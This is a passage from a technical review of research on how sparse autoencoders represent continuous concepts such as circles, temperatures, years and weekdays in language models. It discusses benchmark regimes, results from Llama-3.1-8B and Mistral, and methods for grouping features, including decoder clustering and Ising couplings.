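Bhalla and colleagues describe three regimes. At the lowest budgets, many shapes share the same features, and each shape is spread across unrelated groups of features. At intermediate budgets, a compact set of features spans each shape's subspace. At high budgets, many redundant features are active at each point and no longer respond to anything specific. Restricted R² peaks near k = 4 and falls at lower and higher values.

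Bhalla and colleagues saw a similar progression in the couplings between features, which form a block for each shape if the SAE keeps the shapes apart. The blocks were faint at low k, clean at a k of about 8 to 16, and fragmented at high k. Even outside the capture regime, they could recover groups of features by analysing these couplings.

Only the budget, k, differed between runs, so this is good evidence that k can move an SAE from one form to another. A plausible explanation is that a faithful compact code uses several active features per shape, while a single local feature gives a rough approximation on its own. *Structuring Sparsity* uses this argument to explain why tiling becomes the best solution as k decreases. In the circle calculation, too, a TopK SAE with one active feature had to tile.

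At high budgets, a TopK SAE must use its whole budget even when fewer features would do. At k = 25 it has more than twice as many active features as a compact code needs on average, and the loss doesn't penalize redundancy. A compact code could still reconstruct everything, but many redundant codes do so equally well. Dilution at high budgets therefore shows that training doesn't favor the compact code once the budget exceeds what the shapes require, not that SAEs are unable to represent the shapes compactly.

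Fel and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, ran a related experiment. They summed points from known manifolds, matched each manifold to the unit whose activity best predicted its presence, and measured how much of the manifold's variance that unit reconstructed. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for featurizers trained to use groups and 0.99 for an oracle. They attribute the low score to shattering. But for an SAE the unit is presumably a single feature, and no single feature could reconstruct a circle even under compact capture, so the score can't be used to distinguish compact capture from tiling.

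### Why the peak at four is puzzling

The reported peak in restricted R² near k = 4 is hard to reconcile with the 10.5 active features that a compact code needs on average. At k = 4, only one feature is active per shape, which is enough to capture a segment but none of the other shapes in the table.

With one active feature per shape, the best code for a circle uses as many tiles as the dictionary has room for. Dividing 512 features equally among 48 shapes gives each shape ten or eleven features. Ten tiles would have a restricted R² of about 0.19 with two features, while a compact code at k = 16 would have 0.50 with two features and 1.00 with all four. If training found the best code at every budget, the peak should therefore come at a budget much higher than 4.

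One possible explanation is that restricted R² increases with concentration as well as accuracy. Suppose that at k = 4 an SAE represents a circle with the four features of the compact code, but activates only one at a time. The reconstruction error would be large, so this wouldn't count as capture, but the code would still score 0.41 with two features and 0.82 with four. The diluted code in the table scores only 0.15 and 0.31, even though its 24 features together reconstruct the circle perfectly. The peak could therefore mark the budget at which each shape depends on the fewest features, rather than the one at which a few features reconstruct it accurately.

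The drop at budgets below the peak is also less informative than the drop above it, because k = 3 was the only budget tested below 4. At k = 3 the SAE has fewer active features than there are shapes in the sample, so any SAE must leave out a shape or use one feature for more than one shape, whichever form it would otherwise have learned.

The clean blocks at a k of 8 to 16 agree much better with the requirement of 10.5 features, but they don't prove compact capture. A clean block shows that a shape's features depend on one another more than on the features of other shapes, but the group could be any size. Bhalla and colleagues note that shattering should also produce clear groups, because features that exclude one another have strong negative couplings. The size and signed cohesion of the groups at each budget would show which form the SAEs learned there.

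The budget at the peak, k = 4, is also the number of shapes in each sample. A version of the benchmark with only circles could test whether the peak depends on the number of shapes or on their total embedding dimension. The peak should stay at k = 4 in the first case and move to k = 8 in the second. With only tori, the two predictions would be k = 4 and k = 16.

### Whether the low-budget regime is shattering

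Bhalla and colleagues call the low-budget regime shattering, but their description of it doesn't match their definition well. In shattering, features divide up a single shape, each covering its own patch. But the features they report at low k are shared across different shapes, which is a failure to separate the shapes.

Shattering and mixing between shapes can occur together. A feature might respond to a short arc of one circle, a small patch of a sphere and one end of a segment. Such a feature would be narrow on each shape, but it would also link the groups and blur the blocks. The faint blocks at low k therefore suggest that at least some mixing occurs there. Pure shattering, with a separate set of tiles for every shape, should look quite different, and the reported results don't clearly show it at any budget.

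Under pure shattering, a feature has a narrow but accurate label, such as one stretch of one circle, whereas a feature shared across shapes has no single correct label. Raising the budget could make a shared feature easier to interpret, even though it makes the code less sparse.

Goodfire describes dilution as conceptually between shattering and compact capture, since its features are partly shared between points. In the benchmark, however, shattering gives way to compact capture and then to dilution as k rises. An SAE in the dilution regime may therefore have too large a k for the shapes in its data, and raising k wouldn't necessarily bring it closer to compact capture.

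### What uniform mixing leaves out

Every shape in the benchmark has the same frequency and average size, so the benchmark cannot show whether an SAE gives common concepts more features, as the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues predicts. In real text, dozens of features could tile a common concept while a rare one gets a single feature or none, at the same k.

The shapes also occur independently of one another, whereas real concepts are often correlated. For example, texts about July mention hot days more often than texts about January do. An SAE could therefore use one feature for hot summer days to cover part of the month circle and part of the temperature curve, instead of a separate feature for each. Such combined features help much less when the shapes occur independently, so the shapes are probably easier to separate here than they would be in a language model.

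The benchmark also leaves out variation in strength, which seemed to stop ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs from tiling a circle. Each circle is either absent or present at full strength. TopK SAEs should be less sensitive to this variation, but when four shapes differ in strength, the strongest could take up most of the active features and leave the weakest with only one.

Finally, every sample contains exactly four shapes, which suits an SAE that activates exactly k features. In ordinary text, the number of concepts present at each token probably varies a lot, so a TopK SAE would have more active features than it needs at some tokens and too few at others. The same manifold could then look diluted in one sentence and shattered in another, even with the same SAE settings.

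## Nine continuous concepts in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues built the shapes in their benchmark, so they knew the exact geometry of each one. In a real language model, they had to estimate each shape from the model's activations. They chose nine concepts, gave Llama-3.1-8B texts in which each concept took many values, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19 of 32.

### The texts

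| Concept | Apparent shape | Texts | Wording or source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | paraboloid | about 900 | "The hex code … is for the color" |
| Temperature | line | 150 | "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside" |
| Age | line | 99 | "They are … years old." |
| Geography | branching tree | about 4,000 | "The geographical coordinates … are in the country of" |
| Day of the week | circle | 420 | "It's (time) on (day)" |
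| Year | helix | 199 | "The date is (year)" |
| Formality | line | 1,000 | sentences from an existing dataset |
| Sentence length | line | 5,000 | WikiText |
| Political leaning | one-dimensional | varies | texts expanded by GPT-5 |

A "line" here can be curved, as it is for temperature, and a paraboloid is a bowl-shaped surface. The formality sentences come from a 2016 dataset by Ellie Pavlick and Joel Tetreault.

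The templates for the first six concepts keep almost everything else in the sentence constant. Sentences that differ in formality, length or political leaning also differ in topic and vocabulary, so much of the variation in their activations is unrelated to the concept.

The last token also affects how the features can be interpreted. Every temperature prompt ends in "outside" and every age prompt in a full stop, so differences between activations must come from earlier in the sentence. The weekday prompts end in the name of the day, so a feature that responds to the word "Monday" would look like a tile of the weekday circle. The geography prompts stop just before the model names a country. Countries are discrete, so one feature per country would describe the model accurately without splitting up a continuous concept.

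The 420 weekday prompts combine each of the seven days with 60 times of day. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times hardly change the activations in this model, so the activations for these prompts probably form seven clusters with very little in between.

### The SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. Each SAE had 8 or 16 times as many features as the activation vector has entries. They set the number of active features per token to 64, 128 or 256. An SAE with an L1 penalty has no such setting, so they varied the penalty's weight instead.

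Of the 25 SAEs they list, nine fall just short of their cut-off of 85% of variance explained, at 0.841 to 0.849:

| Architecture | SAEs listed | Above 0.85 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 5 | 3 | 0.845–0.862 |
| BatchTopK | 4 | 3 | 0.849–0.883 |
| JumpReLU | 6 | 4 | 0.841–0.879 |
| Matryoshka | 5 | 4 | 0.847–0.887 |
| Standard, with L1 | 5 | 2 | 0.841–0.961 |

For most architectures the cut-off hardly matters, since the SAEs on either side of it reconstruct about equally well. Oddly, the best L1 SAE, at 0.961, has the heaviest penalty in the set (0.1), while an SAE of the same width with a penalty of 0.03 explains only 0.867 of the variance. A heavier penalty should make reconstruction worse, so either the table contains an error or something else differed between the two runs. If the 0.961 is right, that SAE, one of only two L1 SAEs above the cut-off, may activate far more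 features per token than the others.

Some of the SAEs also look undertrained. At a budget of 128, doubling the width of the TopK SAE lowered the variance it explained from 0.861 to 0.848. A wider dictionary could match a narrower one by ignoring its extra features, so training probably stopped before the wider SAE reached its best solution.

### No small group reconstructs the curves

In the benchmark, restricted R² measured the share of a shape's true contribution that n chosen features could reconstruct. The true contribution of a concept such as temperature to a Llama activation is unknown, so the target here is presumably the variation among the activations for that concept's texts.

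Averaged over concepts and SAEs, restricted R² keeps rising as Bhalla and colleagues add features and levels off only well past the embedding dimension of each manifold. They take this to mean that the SAEs have no compact group of features for these concepts. They place the SAEs in the dilution regime, where many overlapping features each contribute part of the reconstruction.

The comparison with the embedding dimension is too strict. An exact code for a helix centred on the origin may need six non-negative features, although the helix has an embedding dimension of 3. A curve that levels off at twice the embedding dimension would still be compatible with compact capture.

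The embedding dimension of a real curve is uncertain, so a fairer reference is the variance explained by the first n principal components, which is the most that any n directions can explain. If it took ten components to explain 95% of the variance among the temperature activations, an SAE that needed twelve features would be close to the best possible. Bhalla and colleagues report that a few components describe the manifolds well, so the gap between the two curves is probably real for at least some of the concepts.

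Averaging over concepts could also delay the plateau. Suppose an SAE captured the weekdays with four features and the tree of countries with 40. The average would rise until n reached 40, even though both codes were compact. Bhalla and colleagues say the plateau lies beyond the embedding dimension of every manifold. If so, averaging can't be the whole explanation, but separate curves for the nine concepts would still be much easier to interpret than the average.

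### What else could delay the plateau

How they choose the features probably matters more. As in the benchmark, they select features by decoder direction alone, regardless of whether a feature is ever active on the texts. A feature with a suitable direction might respond only to a related concept, such as cooking temperatures, and stay inactive on all 150 weather prompts. It would then take up a place in the group and add nothing to the reconstruction.

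Opposite directions cause a further delay. On a circle, the selection may again miss "left" and "down" after choosing "right" and "up". The score could stay at 0.50 while the selection adds irrelevant features, and reach 1 only much later, once the selection includes the two missing features. Averaging over many concepts and SAEs, with delays of different lengths, would make the score appear to rise slowly and steadily. Choosing each feature by how much its actual activations improve the reconstruction would avoid both problems.

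Templates could make compact capture harder or easier to detect. The temperature prompts share most of their words, so their activations have a large part in common. Unless the selection subtracts this common part, features for talk about the weather would rank ahead of features that distinguish a cold day from a hot one. Once it is subtracted, templates make compact capture easier to detect, because little besides temperature varies. A late plateau for temperature would therefore be much stronger evidence against compact capture than one for formality, where the features also have to account for differences in topic.

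Even within a template, changing the value can bring in other concepts. The prompt for 32 degrees may activate features for freezing water, and the prompt for 1945 may activate features for the end of World War II. These features are not tiles of the temperature or year curve, but they help explain the variance among the activations. An SAE with a perfectly compact code for temperature would still need them to reach a high score.

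### Years: a digit and a decade

Bhalla and colleagues plotted the tuning curves of each SAE's top ten features on the year prompts. The activations vary smoothly along the curve, and the ranges of different features overlap. They compare the pattern to population codes in the brain, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts.

But many of the year features don't cover a single range. In most of the SAEs, some features respond to the last digit of the year, so they are active for one year in every ten, and others respond to the decade. Together, a feature for years ending in 7 and one for the 1980s pick out 1987.

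Ten digit features and about 20 decade features can identify all 199 years with two active at a time, whereas one tile per year would take 199 features. This arrangement doesn't fit the definitions of the regimes well, because a decade feature is an ordinary tile but a digit feature is active at about 20 separate places along the curve. If Llama represents the year as the sum of a digit and a decade, an SAE that separates them has correctly found two simpler concepts. Measured by restricted R², reconstructing the helix would still take about 30 features, and the code would look diluted.

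Llama's tokenizer could explain both kinds of feature more simply. *Date Fragments* (2025) reports that Llama 3 typically splits dates into three-digit tokens, so 10271606 becomes 102, 716 and 06. By the same rule, 1987 would become 198, which is the decade, and 7, the final digit, where Bhalla and colleagues recorded the activation. A feature that responds to the token "7" would activate every ten years whether or not Llama represents time as a helix.

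Adding a few words after the year, as the temperature prompts do after the number, would give every prompt the same last token. If the digit features persisted there, it would be harder to explain them as token detectors. OLMo could provide a second check because, according to *Date Fragments*, it divides dates into two-digit tokens, so 1987 would become 19 and 87. If tokens explain the pattern, OLMo's features should respond to the century and to the last two digits, and some should recur every hundred years instead of every ten.

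Ages and most of the temperatures avoid this problem because they fit into one token and do not end the sentence. The features for cold weather and extreme heat are at opposite ends of the temperature curve, and Goodfire says the regions that features cover on such manifolds differ in both size and location. This is better evidence of tiling than the year features are. The features for hue and sentence length are less clear-cut. Bhalla and colleagues describe them as having mixed selectivity, a neuroscience term for cells that respond to several things at once.

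### Rebuilding a curve piece by piece

Bhalla and colleagues also show how the reconstructions change as they keep more features. At first, the features reconstruct only part of the manifold, and each added feature reconstructs another region, until together they cover all of it.

The pieces come from how the encoder works. Hindupur and colleagues show that the code of a ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK SAE is an affine function of its input (a linear map plus a constant) as long as the same features stay active. While they do, the SAE reconstructs the curve inside one flat subspace. When one feature switches off and another switches on, the reconstruction continues in a different flat subspace.

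This happens under compact capture too. Take the four-feature code for a circle and add the features one at a time:

| Features kept | What the reconstruction looks like | Restricted R² |
|---|---|---|
| right | a horizontal segment from the centre | 0.25 |
| right, up | the upper-right quarter of the circle; all other points on two straight segments | 0.50 |
| right, up, left | the upper half; the lower half flattened onto the horizontal axis | 0.75 |
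| right, up, left, down | the whole circle | 1.00 |

Even here the circle appears one region at a time, so piecewise reconstruction alone is not evidence of tiling. The number of features needed to complete the circle is more informative. A compact code needs only four, while a fine tiling keeps adding short arcs long after that. The pictures from Llama therefore add little to the evidence from restricted R², although they do show that the SAEs preserve the curves as a whole.

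### Regions of different architectures

For the weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues compared SAE architectures by mapping which feature responds most strongly in each part of the space around the circle. They sampled points in the space of the top three principal components, passed each point through an SAE and coloured it by its most active feature. They sized the points by reconstruction error, assuming that an SAE reconstructs a point better if the model could plausibly produce it.

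Every SAE had features selective for individual days, but the boundaries between their regions differed. A TopK SAE separates the days by angle, and an L1 SAE separates them with boundaries that need not all meet at one point. The encoder formulas explain why. If feature i has encoder weights wᵢ and offset bᵢ, the boundary between the regions where features i and j are strongest is

TopK: (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x = 0

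L1: (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x = bⱼ − bᵢ

Both equations describe flat boundaries, but only the TopK boundaries must all pass through the origin.

The origin in these formulas is the origin of the whole activation space, but the weekdays form a ring around their own average, which may be far from that origin. A TopK boundary can therefore be as far off the ring's centre as an L1 boundary. The difference between the two should be clearest for concepts whose intensity varies, because intensity moves a point towards or away from the origin.

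The differences also fall mainly where they may not matter. If Llama represents the days as seven separate states, any set of boundaries that puts each state in its own region describes the model equally well. The maps then show how each SAE would treat activations that the model seldom or never produces. Weighting the points by reconstruction error helps only partly, because an SAE can also reconstruct points off the manifold well. The four-feature code, for example, reconstructs the empty centre of the circle perfectly. Temperature would be a better subject for the comparison because it has no known gaps between values.

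Bhalla and colleagues also trained SpaDE, an SAE that reconstructs an activation as a weighted average of landmark points instead of a sum of directions. It explained only about 62% of the variance. They prove that landmarks cannot separate two concepts that are present together. If the concepts lie in perpendicular subspaces, the second always contributes a vector of length at least δ, and the landmarks cover the combined data to within ε, then every landmark is at least δ − ε from the first concept's manifold. Each landmark therefore has to represent a combination, such as a hot Tuesday. Covering seven days and 20 temperatures takes 140 landmarks but only 27 tiles made of directions, because an SAE that uses directions can add a day to a temperature.

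### Dilution or plain tiling

The evidence from Llama makes it unlikely that two or three features capture each concept, at least for temperature, where separate features cover opposite ends of the curve. The evidence is much weaker on whether the SAEs dilute the concepts or tile them, because restricted R² rises slowly in both cases. Overlapping tuning curves rule out tiles that never share an input, but not tiling with some overlap. The ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also overlap, and only two or three of them are active at once.

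Bhalla and colleagues also point to the mixture of positive and negative couplings between features within each group. Dilution would produce this mixture, but so would the four-feature code for a circle. Support size and receptive-field spread, which they measured in the benchmark, would be more informative here, as would the number of features from one concept's group that are active on a single prompt. For temperature, two active features out of 20 would suggest tiling, and ten would suggest dilution.

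In the benchmark, dilution appeared when k was larger than the shapes required, and it is unclear whether k is also too large in the Llama SAEs. Apart from the L1 outlier, they leave about 11% to 16% of the variance unexplained, which suggests that they don't have a surplus of active features. But raising k from 64 to 256 in the narrower TopK SAE increased the variance explained only from 0.852 to 0.862, so most of the additional features contributed very little. They may be redundant, as dilution implies, or the SAE may not have trained long enough to use them well.

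A short templated prompt could also leave surplus budget when ordinary text does not. A sentence about the temperature outside probably involves fewer concepts than a paragraph of a court ruling, but a TopK SAE activates the same number of features on both. If surplus budget causes the dilution, the temperature curve should depend on fewer features at k = 64 than at k = 256. Bhalla and colleagues already have TopK SAEs of the same dictionary width at both budgets, so they could check this by plotting restricted R² for each.

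## Days of the week: finding the features that belong together

Researchers who already know the variable can plot tuning curves against it to see which features cover which part of the scale. But for an SAE with 32,768 features, they don't have a list of the variables it represents, so they have to work out from the features themselves which ones describe the same concept. The days of the week have been the standard test case because the expected answer, a circle in calendar order, is easy to recognise.

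### When a concept needs more than one dimension

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues began with a definition. A cloud of points in a plane might represent one two-dimensional concept, or two one-dimensional concepts that happen to occur together. They call a representation *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts in either of these ways:

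- The two parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude are their example, and they count as two concepts.
- The representation is a mixture, in which some of the inputs lie in a lower-dimensional slice and the rest lie elsewhere. Their example is dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

A representation is *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts or into a mixture with a lower-dimensional part. A continuous circle is irreducible. However it is rotated, knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, so the coordinates are not independent. It also has no lower-dimensional part, because no straight line contains more than two of its points.

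Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information (how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other) over all rotations, so a higher value means the cloud is harder to separate. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a thin band around a straight line. The band's width on each side of the line is a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from it.

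These scores are poor at distinguishing a continuous ring from separate points arranged in a ring. On an ideal continuous circle, the best band contains about 22% of the points. If the seven days were seven tight, equally common clusters, the best band would contain two of them, or 29%. Both arrangements have high mutual information at every rotation. Under the strict definition, the seven clusters would count as a mixture. A good score therefore shows that representing the days takes a plane, but not that the model uses the parts of the ring between them.

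### Clustering by direction

To search a whole dictionary, Engels and colleagues relied on tiling. They argue that a sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from covering a circle with two features that are always active together. It should learn many features in the circle's plane instead, and neighbouring ones should have similar decoder directions. Their method has three steps:

1. Group the features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.
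2. For each group, reconstruct the activations from that group's features alone, and skip inputs on which none of them is active.
3. Apply principal component analysis to the reconstructions and look for irreducible shapes, by eye or with the two scores.

They first tried the clustering on synthetic points that each lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. An SAE with 64 features learned directions in one plane or the other, and the clustering separated the two sets of features perfectly.

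In GPT-2 small, the researchers divided about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected about half of the clusters by hand. In three of them, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. When all 1,000 clusters were ranked by a combination of the two scores, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another reasonable way of combining the scores put the months 105th. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

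For Mistral 7B, they trained SAEs with 65,536 features, too many for the same clustering algorithm. Instead, they linked each feature to the two with the most similar directions, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters at layer 8. They inspected roughly 2,000 of them and found the days and months again, but no other clear case. The Mistral circles also contained some extra words in sensible places. "Weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

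Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few multidimensional concepts. They may have failed to recognise some shapes, most of these concepts may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak to detect them, or there may be few to find.

The clustering could also miss concepts that an SAE represents compactly. On a plain circle, the four features of the compact code are at least 90 degrees apart, so no pair would pass the 0.5 similarity threshold and the method would not group them. Neighbors among seven equally spaced tiles are 51 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.62, so the method would link them in a chain. Its success in finding the days and months therefore suggests that these SAEs tile them. The Mistral SAEs were especially likely to do so because their penalty sums the square roots of the activations, which penalizes splitting an activation between two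 features more than an L1 penalty does.

### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues tested the circles on calendar arithmetic, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Two of the three models could do at least some of it:

| Model | Weekday problems correct | Month problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
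| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2's results are about what guessing would give, so a model can have a clean circle and still be unable to calculate with it.

For the other two models, the researchers trained a linear probe to map the activations at the day or month token onto a circle. They replaced the circle coordinates with those of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. If the model used the circle, its answer should change to match the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other day, and usually better than copying only the first five principal components.

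They also tried the plane that the clustering had found in Mistral, which tests the features more directly. They took the logit of the original answer, meaning the raw score the model gives it as a next token, and subtracted the logit of the answer for the new day, so a negative value means the change worked. At layer 8, the average was −2.01 with the SAE's plane and −2.58 with the ordinary probe. When they applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave −2.32, but the ordinary probe gave 0.03. The clustering had therefore found a plane that Mistral uses, and it carried over to layer 6 better than the plane fitted to the task.

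One experiment tested how Mistral uses the plane by moving the activation to positions across it and recording which day scored highest. The highest-scoring day depended mainly on the angle. But the answer can only be one of seven days, so this result fits both a continuous angle and seven separate states.

Gupta and colleagues instead measured how much the output changed as they moved the weekday activation in equal steps around the ring at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Seven regions of low sensitivity, one per day, extended outwards from the ring like spokes. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response, which may explain why earlier steering experiments seemed to show a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands what causes these regions.

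They also examined weekday names in ordinary web text. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, but most of the scatter came from context, which moved all seven days in the same direction. After they subtracted this common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven clusters remained. So for Llama, a grouping method has to group seven separate day features.

### Why similar directions are not enough

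Bhalla and colleagues argue against grouping features by their decoder directions. The features that span a subspace under compact capture can be perpendicular to one another. Under tiling, features for distant parts of a curve point in different directions, and two opposite tiles on a circle have a cosine similarity of −1.

The second problem is less serious than the first, because a clustering method can link distant tiles through the ones between them. This works only if the chain has no gaps. A feature for cold weather and one for extreme heat would end up in separate groups if the features for mild temperatures were missing, or if other concepts had pulled their directions away from the curve. Chains are also harder to form on higher-dimensional shapes, where neighbouring tiles can be much further apart.

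Co-activation, or how often features are active on the same inputs, is also evidence of which features belong together. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) grouped features using five measures of co-activation and found that the groups also appeared to occupy their own regions of the space of decoder directions, so the two kinds of evidence seem to overlap, at least for broad groups. Engels and colleagues had suggested combining them by linking features that have either similar directions or a high Jaccard similarity (among inputs that activate at least one of the two features, the share that activate both).

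But features can be active together for reasons unrelated to a shared manifold. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used co-occurrence to group features into "families" in SAEs trained on document embeddings. Plots of the families' principal components showed that they were not manifolds or irreducible structures. Many documents activated only one feature of a family, and these documents formed straight lines in the plots.

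### Direct and indirect dependence

Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model to separate direct from indirect dependence. Physicists introduced it to describe magnets, and neuroscientists later applied it to recordings of neurons. It describes each feature by a variable s, which is +1 when the feature is active and −1 when it is not, and gives each pattern of activity a probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jₐᵦ·sₐ·sᵦ + Σ hₐ·sₐ )

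The first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. The *field* hₐ accounts for how often feature a is active. The *coupling* Jₐᵦ measures how strongly a and b go together (positive) or exclude each other (negative) when every other feature is held fixed. According to *Statistical physics of pairwise probability models* (2009), this distribution has the most entropy, and so the fewest extra assumptions, of any that match the data's averages and pairwise correlations.

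Three features, A, B and C, are enough to show the difference between the regimes. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 tokens in each case:

| Active features | Capture | Shattering | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 810 | 694 | 702 |
| A only | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| B only | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| C only | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| A and B | 10 | 2 | 60 |
| B and C | 10 | 2 | 60 |
| A and C | 10 | 2 | 1 |
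| All three | 100 | 0 | 17 |
| Coupling A–B | 0.75 | −0.49 | 0.66 |
| Coupling B–C | 0.75 | −0.49 | 0.66 |
| Coupling A–C | 0.75 | −0.49 | −0.32 |
| Signed cohesion | 1 | −1 | 0.33 |

Each coupling is a quarter of the logarithm of an odds ratio, with the third feature held fixed. For A and C under dilution, with B inactive, it is

J = ¼ · ln( (1 × 702) / (50 × 50) ) = −0.32

Using the rows in which B is active gives almost the same value.

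In the capture column, the three features are usually active together, as they would be if all three were needed to reconstruct every point. In the shattering column, each is active on its own part of the curve. The dilution column shows part of a larger group in which B overlaps with both A and C, but A and C cover different stretches. Two of the couplings in this column are positive and one is negative, so the signed cohesion is (2 − 1)/3.

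The dilution column also shows why couplings can be more informative than correlations. A and C are each active on 128 tokens, so they would coincide on about 16 if they were independent. They coincide on 18, which makes their correlation very slightly positive. But they coincide only because both tend to accompany B. Given B's state, they exclude each other, so their coupling is negative.

This correction works only for influences that the data include. *Ising models for networks of real neurons* points out that leaving out one unit creates a three-way interaction among any three units coupled to it, which a pairwise model cannot represent. The same should happen if researchers fit the model to a subset of the features, or if two features depend on a topic that the SAE has no feature for.

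### From couplings to groups

The pipeline of Bhalla and colleagues has four steps.

First, they reduce every activation to on or off. This discards the activation's strength, which matters for locating a point on a curve but matters less for deciding which features belong to the curve.

Second, they fit the couplings. Computing the exact likelihood would require a sum over all 2^c possible activity patterns of c features, so they maximise the pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts each feature from all the others. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) applies the same idea to attention heads, using one logistic regression per head. A penalty, chosen with a criterion that favours models with fewer couplings, limits spurious ones.

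Third, they look for communities, which are sets of features linked more strongly to one another than to the rest. They run Louvain, a standard algorithm, on the absolute values of the couplings. They have to ignore the sign because the features of a shattered manifold exclude one another, which makes the couplings between them negative.

Finally, they apply principal component analysis to the activations of each community's features. If a few components explain most of the variance and the next ones explain far less, they take this drop, called a spectral gap, as a sign that the community has a low-dimensional shape.

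Two of these steps seem likely to work badly for the clearest form of tiling. Mutual exclusion is hard to detect between rare features. In an SAE with 32,768 features and 64 active per token, the average feature is active on one token in 512, so two unrelated features would be active together on about one token in 262,000. Ruling out chance at the usual 5% level would take nearly 800,000 tokens without a coincidence, and that is for just one of more than 500 million pairs in the dictionary. Overlapping features are much easier to link, because even a few coincidences are far more than chance would produce.

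The spectral check has a different problem. If twelve equally common month features are active one at a time and with equal strength, their activations vary equally in eleven directions, so the spectrum has no gap and the check misses the circle. A check on the reconstructed vectors, where Engels and colleagues looked for shapes, would find it.

### Five measures of similarity

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of whether two features belong together, using colours, days and temperature in Llama-3.1-8B. They took the top three features for each concept and checked whether each measure was high for pairs from the same concept and low for pairs from different concepts.

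| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine similarity | directions | failed to separate the concepts |
| Pearson correlation | strengths of activation | failed to separate the concepts |
| Pointwise mutual information | coincidences relative to chance | not among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | how often one feature is active when the other is | among the two clearest |
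| Ising coupling | direct dependence, with other features fixed | among the two clearest |

This is a very small test. Nine features form 36 pairs, only nine of which are within a concept, and the result is based on looking at the patterns rather than on an error rate. Colours, weekdays and temperatures also rarely appear in the same sentence, so they should be easy to tell apart. Separating days from months, or temperatures from seasons, would be a harder and more useful test.

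The choice of features may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If Bhalla and colleagues chose the top three with the stepwise selection they used for restricted R², the procedure favoured features with different directions. It would also have left out the features between those three, breaking the chains of similar features that cosine clustering depends on. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the success of Engels and colleagues, who clustered whole dictionaries.

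Conditional co-activation, which requires only counting, did about as well as the Ising couplings. The couplings should do better when features are linked through a third feature or exclude each other, but this comparison doesn't show that they do. If the features for each concept had excluded each other, their conditional co-activation would have been close to zero and the measure would have failed. Its success suggests that the top features for these concepts often overlap, which is some evidence against pure shattering in Llama.

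Bhalla and colleagues also compared ways of displaying each group. Projecting the model's activations onto the subspace spanned by the three decoder directions showed the geometry of days and colours more faithfully than the alternatives, including plotting the three features' own activations. But the projection takes only the subspace from the SAE and the points themselves from the model, so it shows that the group identifies the right subspace, not that three activations are enough to specify a day.

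### A group for scientific uncertainty

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the pipeline on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features, an average of 64 active per input, without specifying any concepts in advance. It found separate communities for temperature, colours and political leaning. Their examples do not include days of the week.

It also found a group nobody had been looking for, whose features respond to uncertainty in scientific writing. Position along the group's curve seems to correspond to the degree of measurement error or imprecision in the text. Templates would not have revealed this group, because someone has to think of a variable before writing a template for it. Gurnee and colleagues had wished for this kind of discovery after their work on character counts.

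It is one good example, though, and the evidence for it is a plot. Bhalla and colleagues don't report how many communities the pipeline returned or what share had a recognisable shape, so the rate of false discoveries is unknown. They also didn't intervene on the uncertainty group, as Engels and colleagues did on Mistral's weekday plane. A natural test would be to shift activations along the group's curve and check whether the model's wording becomes more or less cautious.

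They describe recovery after training as a workaround that is "possible but unreliable". The boundaries between groups blur under dilution, the condition in which they place the Llama SAEs. Features that respond to several concepts make this worse, because the community algorithm has to assign each feature to one group. If a feature for the final digit 7 helps represent both years and ages, one of those groups will be missing it. Goodfire also doubts that grouping features after training is the most efficient approach and is working on architectures that look for manifolds directly.

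### Later ways of grouping features

Other recent work also groups features after training, mostly with simpler statistics. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures normalised mutual information between the on/off states of two features. It keeps the top 1% of pairs, applies another community-detection algorithm and drops communities with fewer than four features, which leaves 814 communities. Mutual information can detect exclusion as well as coincidence, but it is close to zero for rare features that exclude each other. If two features are each active on 1% of samples, the measure is 1 when they always coincide, about 0.3 when they coincide half the time, and 0.002 when they never do. Such a method should find features that overlap but miss a manifold shattered into features that are never active together.

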